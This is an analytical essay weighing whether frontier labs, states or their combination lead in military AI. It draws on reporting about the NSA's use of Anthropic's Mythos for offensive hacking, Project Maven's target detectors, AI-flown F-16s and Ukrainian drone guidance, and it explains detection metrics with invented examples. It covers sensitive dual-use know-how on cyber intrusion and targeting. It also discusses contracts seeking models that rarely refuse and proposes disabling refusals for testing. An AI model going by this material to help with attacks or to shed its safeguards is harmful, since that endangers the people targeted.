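If this view is right, labs will have their clearest lead in cyber operations, at least in finding and exploiting flaws in software that anyone can obtain. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra already fit that prediction. States' advantage in getting into particular networks would shrink if models became good at breaking in on their own.

Labs should also lead in influence operations, where states would be their customers or would run models that anyone can download.

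General models will probably match or overtake military software at recognising vehicles, buildings and people in drone video and describing what is happening. They are likely to catch up quickly at finding targets in clear images and more slowly at finding camouflaged equipment. Weapon guidance will probably stay with small specialised programs that fit on a drone and react in time, although a general model might write or train them.

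If this view is right, commercial models will be best at transcribing, translating and summarising the messages that signals intelligence agencies collect. Labs could also overtake agencies in code-breaking, so a lab's discovery of a serious weakness in a widely used cipher would be evidence for this view.

General models should do worst at electronic warfare, though they could still help engineers write signal-processing software. A fair test would be to give a general model and a specialised system the same secret recordings and measure which adapts faster to a radar new to both. If the general model adapted faster, states would have much less reason to expect a lasting lead in any of these fields.

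## The case that the lead comes from joining a lab's model to a state's data and access

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described the terms, using more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies provide their best language models and advise on AI strategy. In return they may receive test datasets for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

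People who hold the third view expect dangerous abilities to come from arrangements like this one. A lab may have a model that can plan an intrusion and write the code for it, but no access to a foreign army's network. An agency may have that access but too few skilled people to make full use of it. On this view, neither has the ability alone, and the lead goes to whoever first combines the model with the access.

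Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, made this argument about hacking in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. He thinks governments are unlikely to control the most capable general-purpose systems, and that secret tools, techniques or datasets for applying those systems to offensive operations are more likely to matter. Countries already have similar defensive technology but very different offensive tools, and secrecy could preserve that difference. A government could then keep a lead in AI for hacking without leading in AI generally.

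Lohn calls his assessments preliminary, and his paper gives a reason to doubt this one. Useful data is easy to generate in cyber operations, where an AI system could fight simulated battles against itself, much as earlier systems taught themselves chess and Go. A lab can do that without secret data. The argument may therefore be stronger for radar, where secret recordings are harder to replace.

### From a lab's model to a live operation

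The model first has to get onto a classified network. Anthropic's Claude did so through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the secure software and hosting, according to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in computer networks, was testing commercial models and building systems that let its operators switch between them. Its AI chief was open even to foreign models.

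The agency then has to give the model its secrets, and the simplest way is to let the model look them up. If an analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches a secure library of documents that she has clearance to read and passes the relevant ones to the model, which writes an answer. The system can delete the exchange afterwards. The model doesn't change, so an analyst working on Iraq can't use it to get secrets about China.

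Training on the documents could teach the model more, such as what a particular kind of vehicle looks like from above. But the model would then contain the secrets, and anyone using it might be able to extract them. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares government data for AI systems, told German that an Iraq analyst might ask such a model for the real names of agents in Asia. An agency could train a separate model for each group of cleared staff, but each would learn from less data.

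In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting generative AI companies train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the plan was to put a copy of a company's model and the secret data together in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Officials first wanted to test how well models performed with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts had allowed companies to train older image-recognition models on classified data, but the language models on classified networks could only read secret documents, not be trained on them. The report described plans and gave no results.

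Next, someone has to connect the model to the access that the state already has. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). That figure includes defensive work, but no AI company has anything comparable. Connecting a large model to a hidden foothold is awkward because, as Lohn points out, a program hiding on someone else's computer may have little memory or computing power. A large model can run elsewhere and send instructions, but the traffic may alert the defenders. A fairly small model may therefore work best.

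Finally, the operation needs legal authority, and the company's contract may permit less than the law does. American law treats military operations (Title 10) separately from intelligence work (Title 50). OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company's February 2026 agreement did not cover Title 50 work, though Fortune (2026) noted that the two kinds of work can look very similar in practice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would have to modify the contract before serving agencies such as the NSA, according to The Intercept (2026). So a military command might be able to use a model for a task when the NSA could not.

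### The NSA and Claude Mythos

The fullest public example of a joint system is the NSA's use of Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Most of the roughly 40 organisations with access at the time used the model to look for flaws in their own systems, but Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it.

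*Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relays a June report in the *Financial Times* that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The arrangement was possible because the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic exempted the NSA. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report.

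The NSA then lost some of that access. On 12 June the Trump administration restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, and the company pulled back their release. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some analysts could no longer use Mythos 5, though the agency might still have earlier versions. The teams that test government networks by attacking them reportedly lost access too, because their permission came through Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. The Commerce Department later allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to GovConWire.

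By August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, was saying publicly, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or receiving a model for security testing. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA was using or whether any company had given it an unreleased one. The article also cited a *New York Times* report that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

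These reports leave out most of the evidence the joint-system argument needs. None of them confirms that Mythos helped in a live intrusion, or that Anthropic's engineers took part in one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* said the engineers were there to adapt the model, but that could mean anything from training it on stolen network maps to connecting it to the agency's software. The reports also don't compare the NSA's version with the one other organisations used.

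### How much adaptation adds

If adaptation made a great difference, replacing the underlying model should be slow and expensive. The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified AI work had moved to other companies' models. Maven, the military's main system for analysing surveillance and finding targets, had finished the move months earlier. Michael said its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok faster.

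Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, so his account of users' satisfaction is weak evidence. The speed of the change is more informative, and suggests that most of the military's own contribution was the data and software around the model, which a new model could also use. That fits the third view, since the state kept its data and software and replaced the lab's model. It also fits the view that general models matter most, if users were happier because the new model was better.

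The NSA's exception suggests that models are only partly replaceable. When the agency wanted Mythos in April, few models had similar hacking ability, and the government made an exception to its own ban to keep it. The government would have had less reason to do so if the NSA's secret tools had made an ordinary model just as good.

Several start-ups are betting that adaptation matters more than this. Smack Technologies raised $32 million to train models on military intelligence and the experience of people who have run operations. Its co-founder Andrew Markoff told Defense One, in *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, that models like Claude can't work out which munitions must be where and when in a complicated raid. But ordinary planning software can handle many such problems, and a general model can write or run that software.

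The start-ups' argument about where a model can run is better. Sherman Williams, who invests in defence companies, said that a model 85 per cent as capable as GPT-5 is more useful if it works on a disrupted battlefield network and GPT-5 is in a data centre that soldiers can't reach. He said these companies adapt open models for secret work and don't try to train better models than OpenAI. OpenAI has left them room by limiting its Pentagon contract to models that run in the cloud, partly to keep its models out of weapons. But the founders and investors are promoting their own businesses, and the article contains no test scores from before and after adaptation.

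Adaptation can also make a model refuse less without making it more skilled. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document. OpenAI said it had rejected that wording in a draft. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that statement hours later. Suppose a standard model refuses half of 100 requests and succeeds at 60 per cent of the rest, so it completes 30. A version with the same skill that never refuses would complete 60.

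### Whether a joint system is a military lead

If a lab can't carry out an operation without the state's access, the state is operationally ahead of it, but the lab may still know a good deal about the resulting capability. OpenAI's contract allows it to place engineers in combat commands, according to The Intercept, and OpenAI said that engineers with security clearance would help the government. Some OpenAI employees would therefore know about a capability they helped build, even if it may be secret from the public and other companies.

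The state may also lose its access to the model. The NSA lost part of its access in June because of a decision elsewhere in its own government, and a company could cause the same problem by ending a contract. An agency could avoid this by running an open-weight model itself, as Grogan proposed. The Pentagon's May agreements included Reflection, which makes open models, according to DW, and that may be one of the company's attractions.

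A state's lead over other states depends on how soon they get a similar model. Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder. Once a rival has a comparable model, it can combine that model with its own secret data and footholds. Any lasting lead would then come from the state's data and access, not the lab's model, as people who expect states to lead would predict. Early access to the model would still matter if the agency used that time to steal information or establish footholds it could keep.

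### The comparison that would settle it

A fair test would give the same tasks to the lab's model with public tools, to the agency's staff and software without that model, and to the two combined. All three should start with the same foothold in the same practice network. Otherwise the lab's model would fail simply because it couldn't reach the target, and no one disputes that it lacks that access. The testers should also turn off the model's refusals, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of skill.

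These invented scores show how the results could favour each view:

| Lab's model alone | Agency without it | Joint system | View favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 80 of 100 | Neither gets far alone |
| 75 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 80 of 100 | Labs lead |
| 40 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 80 of 100 | States lead |

Testing a version that can look up secret documents but was not trained on them would show whether the training is worth the security risk. The agency should repeat the test when the next general model comes out. If that model scores 80 without adaptation, the joint system's lead over labs lasted only until that release, as BloombergGPT's lead did in finance.

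The NSA is well placed to run this test. In June 2026 a presidential order directed it and two other parts of the government to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The NSA would need to add its own adapted systems to the comparison. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that even the developers may not learn how their models did, so the public might never see the scores. Results from the Pentagon's planned trial with commercial satellite images would be easier to publish, but companies can buy those images too, so the trial would provide little evidence about the value of secret data.

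## Drone video: Project Maven compared with civilian computer vision

Project Maven is the US military's programme for picking out objects in drone video and satellite images. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 because its aircraft were filming far more than its analysts could watch. According to Allen (2017), a single drone produced many terabytes a day, and a team working around the clock could study only a fraction of it.

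The name "Maven" now covers both the detectors, which are programs that find a vehicle in a picture, and Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that Palantir built. The platform combines those detections with many other sources and helps officers choose and order strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the two, which are easy to confuse. The platform can make an army faster even if the detectors get no more accurate.

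Drone video is a good first test of whether secret data is a bigger advantage than training at scale. The Pentagon has the footage. Companies and universities have detectors trained on millions of ordinary photographs, as well as large public collections of aerial images.

### How to score a detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label and a confidence score. To test the detector, people first draw their own boxes on the same pictures. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps enough with the human-drawn one. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5.

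Suppose a truck fills a square 10 pixels wide, and the detector draws a box of the right size but two pixels too far right and two too low. The boxes share 64 pixels and together cover 136, so the overlap is 0.47 and the detection fails. If the truck were 100 pixels wide, the same error would leave an overlap of 0.92.

Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles, and the detector reports 90, of which 60 are correct. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, which is 60 out of 90, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of the real vehicles that it found, which is 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent. The F1 score combines the two by dividing twice the number of correct detections by the total of all detections and real vehicles, which gives 120 divided by 190, or 0.63. If the operators set the detector to report only high-confidence detections, precision will usually rise and recall will fall.

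An officer could truthfully call this system either 67 or 60 per cent accurate. The everyday meaning of accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right, which hardly applies here because nobody can count the patches of empty desert that the detector rightly ignored. Most public claims about Maven give a single percentage without specifying what it measures.

Researchers usually report mean average precision, which doesn't depend on one confidence setting. They rank the detections from most to least confident and note the precision each time the detector finds another real object. Suppose a picture contains four trucks and the detector reports five, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Its precision is 1 at the first truck, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The fourth truck, which it misses, counts as 0, so its average precision for trucks is 0.69.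 If the same detector scored 0.31 for buses, its mean average precision over the two classes would be 0.50.

### From a bought demonstration to the field

Maven began with a model that anyone could have bought. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, needed a demonstration to win approval, so a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. It put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The deputy secretary of defense was impressed and approved the project. This account comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on Maven by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

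The early work also relied on commercial software. *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) reported that the Pentagon was using TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software. Google said the military would use it only on unclassified data.

The Pentagon's own contribution was labelled footage. By December 2017, people had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. Allen explained that a detector needs so many because the same truck looks different depending on the camera's height and angle, the image resolution, and whether other objects crowd around it.

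Much of the secret archive was unusable. The team trained its first detectors on thousands of hours of archived video, but Manson told The Wire China that several years' worth of older footage was stored in cupboards and wouldn't work with current systems. The team had to get permission to collect new footage. Volunteers from the armed services labelled it inconsistently, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government and took over much of Maven, now has a contract worth about $700 million for labelling alone.

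In December 2017 Project Maven began using its detectors on video from ScanEagle, a small drone, in the Middle East. They correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and about 80 per cent after just over a week. The figures come from Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), in which the project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, described its early success. The team had updated the software six times in about eight days. Shanahan explained that the new area had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that hadn't appeared in some of the training videos.

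Manson's book, as Kraus summarizes it, gives a less flattering account of the first months. Maven's first users, special operations troops in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

These may be two different deployments, and the figures may measure different things. If more than half the detections are wrong, precision is below 50 per cent. The 80 per cent could also be precision, or it could be the share of properly located objects that the detector labelled correctly, which would leave out many of its mistakes. Shanahan also had a new programme to promote. The improvement within a week is easier to believe than the exact figure, since later users describe similar gains from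 retraining.

### Sixty per cent against eighty-four

The best-known comparison between Maven and people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report, also by Manson. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven does so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 84 and 60 per cent figures, but for objects in general, and has no figure for snow. It says the people were analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the army formation that did most to develop Maven Smart System.

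The snow figure is plausible. Manson later told The Wire China that Maven's detection scores in Ukraine had fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent, and that the software couldn't recognise objects in snow. But Manson reported both figures, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

It is also unclear how anyone measured the 84 per cent. According to Manson, the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also thought the comparison was unfair, because an algorithm can search far more territory than a person and pass what it finds to someone to check.

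An invented example shows why that could matter. Suppose 1,000 pictures each contain one tank, and the analysts have time to examine only 200 of them. If they spot 84 per cent of the tanks in those, they find 168. A detector that spots only 60 per cent but examines every picture finds 600. It may also raise hundreds of false alarms, which the analysts then have to check. So a detector that is worse than a person on each picture can still be worth having, as long as its precision is tolerable and someone actually checks its detections.

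### Why detectors fail in new places

Most photographs on the internet show large objects from the side, in daylight and colour. In drone video, a vehicle is often a few dozen pixels of roof. Much military video is infrared, which records heat, so a recently driven truck stands out, while one parked all night may fade into the ground. Unlike in civilian footage, people on the ground may also be hiding vehicles under nets or putting out decoys.

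A detector can also become less reliable when it is moved to a new place. It learns which patterns of pixels went with the label "tank" in its training pictures. In desert footage, those might include a dark shape on pale ground with a sharp shadow beside it, and these clues disappear in a forest or a snowfield. Engineers call this cause of brittleness domain shift, which means that the pictures in use differ systematically from those in training.

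Maven had this problem repeatedly. Detectors that worked well enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they had trouble recognising tanks and couldn't tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they couldn't be used to check whether a strike had succeeded.

To fix this, the Americans collected more satellite images after Russia's invasion in February 2022, including pictures of the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv, and sent them to the companies that supplied the detectors. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes officers calling Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to ask for a better algorithm, with retraining overnight. This kind of retraining, called fine-tuning, requires people to label the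 new pictures first and hold some back as a test. The scores began to recover, though Manson says it took time and gives no final figure.

The 18th Airborne Corps made such repairs routine as it developed Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon (Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). Each 90-day development cycle ended in an exercise, with engineers present. When soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, they could work with its developers to fix it.

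Even a large, well-targeted collection of images doesn't guarantee accurate recognition. In 2023 the Pentagon began a big effort to gather pictures of Chinese ships, and the resulting software recognised a Chinese destroyer well enough to be demonstrated to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson says the software is still less accurate than anyone would want. Some boats carry only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can make the software lose track of a ship.

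### Public aerial pictures and their scores

Civilian researchers don't have this footage, but they do have a lot of pictures taken from above. Three public datasets are especially well known.

| Dataset | Pictures | Labelled objects |
|---|---|---|
| xView | Satellite images from around the world | About 1 million, in 60 classes |
| DOTA, version 2 | Satellite and aerial images | About 1.8 million, in 18 classes |
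| VisDrone | Drone pictures and video from 14 Chinese cities | About 2.6 million, in 10 classes |

Each of these datasets has several times more labelled objects than Maven had labelled images at the end of 2017, though one image can contain many objects. The Pentagon's innovation unit and the NGA released xView in 2018 to encourage outsiders to work on the problem. The classes are mostly civilian. VisDrone covers pedestrians, bicycles, cars, vans and buses, so training on it does not teach a detector to recognise a rocket launcher.

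In 2025 a detector called Strip R-CNN scored 82.75 per cent mean average precision on the original version of DOTA, while the winner of VisDrone's 2021 contest scored 39.43 per cent. These scores aren't directly comparable as measures of how well civilian detectors handle satellite and drone images, because DOTA's usual score counts any overlap above 0.5 as a detection, whereas VisDrone's averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If a detector draws its box one pixel to the side of a truck 10 pixels wide, the overlap is 0.82, which passes on DOTA but fails VisDrone's three strictest thresholds.

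Maven's 60 per cent isn't comparable with either benchmark score. In the example of the 100 vehicles, the detector had a precision of 67 per cent. If those 90 detections are all it can produce, its average precision can't exceed 60 per cent, because the 40 vehicles it never finds each count as zero. It would probably be well below that, since some false alarms would rank above correct detections. A detector that gets 60 per cent in the field could therefore score 40 on a benchmark, so these figures don't show that Maven is better than the VisDrone winner or worse than Strip R-CNN.

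Civilian benchmarks hardly test domain shift, because their test pictures usually come from the same cities, cameras and seasons as their training pictures. If a detector trained on VisDrone's cities were tested over a snowy battlefield, its score would probably collapse as Maven's did. It might do even worse, having never seen military vehicles, but nobody has published that comparison.

### What Maven could do by 2026

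More is public about Maven's speed than about its accuracy. In 2017 Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Frank Whitworth, who ran the NGA until November 2025, later credited Maven's detectors with helping analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*.

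In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an NGA official says that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that adding large language models raised it to 5,000. According to CSIS, American forces used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

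The higher figure looks like a capacity that the military has not come close to using. Manson told Bateman that American forces had struck about 6,000 targets in the first ten days in Iran, an average of 600 a day. That number also depends on aircraft, missiles and how many targets planners had chosen before the war, so it doesn't measure how much the detectors contributed. Manson says the language models speed up the decisions made after targets are found and do not find targets in pictures themselves, so the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 isn't evidence of better vision.

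Probasco's study reports that in exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven Smart System matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Whitworth said in 2025 that the small team had matched "and even exceed[ed]" that performance (Breaking Defense, 2025). The reduction in staff is hundredfold, but the figure comes from interviews and compares exercises with a real war two decades earlier, before large improvements in satellites and communications. Probasco also attributes much of the gain to software that gives artillery units direct access to satellite images and automatically routes requests for approval. These comparisons don't measure how often the 20 people chose the right target.

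The platform has spread. During the war in Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass as many as 267 possible targets to the Ukrainians in one day. In May 2025, the Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimated that the number had since reached about 80,000, but the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that its user base doubles every six months.

The NGA has begun to test detectors more formally. By 2025 it had written evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation means that a model met the agency's standard, but outsiders can't learn its precision or recall from that. Both matter more as the pace of review rises. One officer described approving the software's suggestions as "Accept. Accept. Accept.", and GZERO Media (2026) reported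 that the ability to cross-check was eroding. A single team approving 5,000 targets in a day would have about 17 seconds for each.

### Which view gains

This case partly supports the view that states lead because of their secret data. Civilian datasets contain few tanks and no Russian military columns, and Maven's scores recovered when it got pictures of the right vehicles in the right place. But the size of the archive mattered less than this view might suggest. Years of desert footage helped little in Ukraine, and some of the older video was never usable. The valuable data was new and labelled, and some of it came from satellites, which companies also operate.

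The view that general-purpose models will reach narrow dangerous capabilities first hasn't been properly tested. Maven's methods came from civilian research, and its suppliers included some of the largest technology companies. But the detectors they supplied were specialised, and Maven uses language models for other tasks. Some general models can use a photograph to work out where a person is, but that doesn't show they can find a camouflaged howitzer in infrared video.

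The combination of a company's model with a state's data and access best explains Maven's history. In Ukraine the government supplied the pictures and the companies retrained the models, and neither could have recovered the scores so quickly alone. The Pentagon also needed companies to keep working on the project. When Google left in 2019, another firm took over maintaining its algorithms, but Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and ended the work. This history is evidence about how the Pentagon obtained a useful system, but it doesn't show that the system is better than one a company could build for itself with a few thousand labelled pictures.

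The NGA is well placed to test the three views. In 2026 it invited companies to submit computer-vision models for a 90-day validation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. It could run Maven's current detector, a civilian detector trained only on public pictures, and a leading general-purpose model on secret footage from a region and season that none of them had trained on. Human analysts would label the same footage under a time limit, and a separate team would establish the right answers. The agency would report precision and recall separately for each type of vehicle, using the same overlap rule for models and analysts.

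It would then give every entrant the same 500 labelled frames from the new region and one night to adapt, and test them again on new footage. If Maven's detector led clearly both times, the secret archive would be very valuable. If the civilian detector caught up overnight, the advantage would go to whoever could get the first few hundred frames, which in a war is usually an army. If the general model did best before it was given any of the new frames, an army would have little reason to keep training its own detectors, except to make ones small enough to run on a drone.

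## Target-finding and weapon guidance: what integration adds

After recognising a tank in drone video, a weapon must still track the tank, fly to it through wind and jamming, and hit it rather than the tractor parked beside it, using a small computer and a cheap camera. Engineers learn to make this work by building and testing weapons, which armed forces and their suppliers can do but AI labs mostly can't. That advantage would shrink if a general-purpose model could learn most of the same skills in a simulator.

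### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16 fighters. Eight teams had spent less than a year teaching their agents to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Heron Systems won, beating Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, in the final. Heron had just 30 employees, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020). Its agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, as DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) describes.

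Nothing about the contest suggests that Heron needed secret combat data. The simulator also made the task easier than a real fight. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Heron's agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. A frontier lab could probably have built a competitive agent.

The military's own contribution began when it put AI agents into a real jet, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. The agents that won in simulation had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that prevent damage to the aircraft, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed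 F-16 for two weeks. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, and the X-62A's two pilots never had to take over.

Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI won. They said the purpose of the flights was to show that they could test such agents safely. The flights are good evidence that a learning agent can fly a fighter without crashing it, but not that it fights better than a pilot.

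Later tests have removed some of the simulator's advantages. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to find and intercept live targets. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, though that count isn't a success rate. The Air Force revealed the tests only in August. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot hand over control with a switch.

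By September AI systems were "routinely" flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The next step is combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, told DARPA that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI would perform in such combat and how much pilots could trust it. Almost six years after the 5–0 win, the programme's test aircraft still carried pilots.

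### The last kilometre in Ukraine

In combat, Ukrainian attack drones perform a much simpler task than dogfighting. A person picks the target on a screen, and the software flies the drone the last 100 to 1,000 metres, even if a jammer cuts the radio link.

In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated that this kind of guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An attack that once took eight or nine drones might take one or two.

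The estimate comes from a study based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. Ukrainian forces also expected these drones to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which is a looser standard than hitting a particular point on it. The new drones were scarce, too. Only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). If the best crews got them first, some of the improvement came from the crews' skill rather than the guidance.

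Russia put a similar feature on its Lancet drone and then apparently dropped it. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and had trouble with vehicles driving over uneven ground.

The technology has since spread. The newsletter Trench Art dates its large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range ones to 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, American-designed drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, in the three months to September. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine evidently finds these drones useful, since it launches thousands a month, but the number launched doesn't show how many hit. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that outside analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May by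 drones of this general type. The analysts could count only the strikes they had evidence for, so dividing their count by the number launched wouldn't give a hit rate.

AI also has a cheap competitor in fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Part of AI's benefit in Ukraine is therefore that it keeps drones working when radio is jammed, which a few kilometres of cable can also do.

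### What the combat data adds

Ukrainian developers usually started with free, public computer-vision models and retrained them on classified footage. According to Breaking Defense, they often tailored the data to one sector of the front and one type of drone, because pictures taken from high above may not help a drone that attacks from near the ground. Companies encrypt the software before installing it, so that Russia can't easily copy it from a captured drone.

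The store of footage that Ukraine opened to partners in March has become a platform called Avengers AI Labs. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the platform holds more than 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other targets. In September Britain became the first foreign government to join, and it invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. Ukraine delays releasing the data to protect its soldiers, so foreign partners may be learning from older tactics than Ukrainian developers are.

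At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would make only 46 hours of continuous video. Raw footage is far more plentiful. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that a separate dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users gained more than 500,000 hours of it in June. As with Project Maven, the labels are probably harder to replace than the video.

Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on its data help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). This is probably the share of known targets that the software helped find. It can't be recall, the share of all targets that the software found, because nobody can count the targets that both the software and the soldiers missed.

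It is also unclear how much of the data has to be secret. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance kit called ZIR that was trained on openly available data. It reportedly recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, and locks on from a kilometre away. A lot of footage from this war is on social media, so a company anywhere could try to train a similar kit. No published test compares ZIR with a kit trained on the classified frames.

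Secret data might matter most for decoys and camouflage. Bondar credits AI with countering them in the study's summary, but a later chapter calls them one of the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition. Both could be true of different systems or at different times. Ukraine is ahead of companies but not necessarily ahead of Russia, whose defence ministry now gives Russian drone developers access to combat data, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

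The value of integration is clearer in Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and cruise missiles by their sound. It covers some 20,000 square kilometres, and each station costs about $500. It usually puts targets on the military's map within 12 seconds, with a reported false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent. The AI came from Respeecher, a start-up that used to make synthetic voices for Hollywood. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of it to retrain the software. A lab could write better software than Respeecher's but couldn't use it to detect these targets, because it has no microphones under the flight path.

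### Anthropic's tests of general-purpose models

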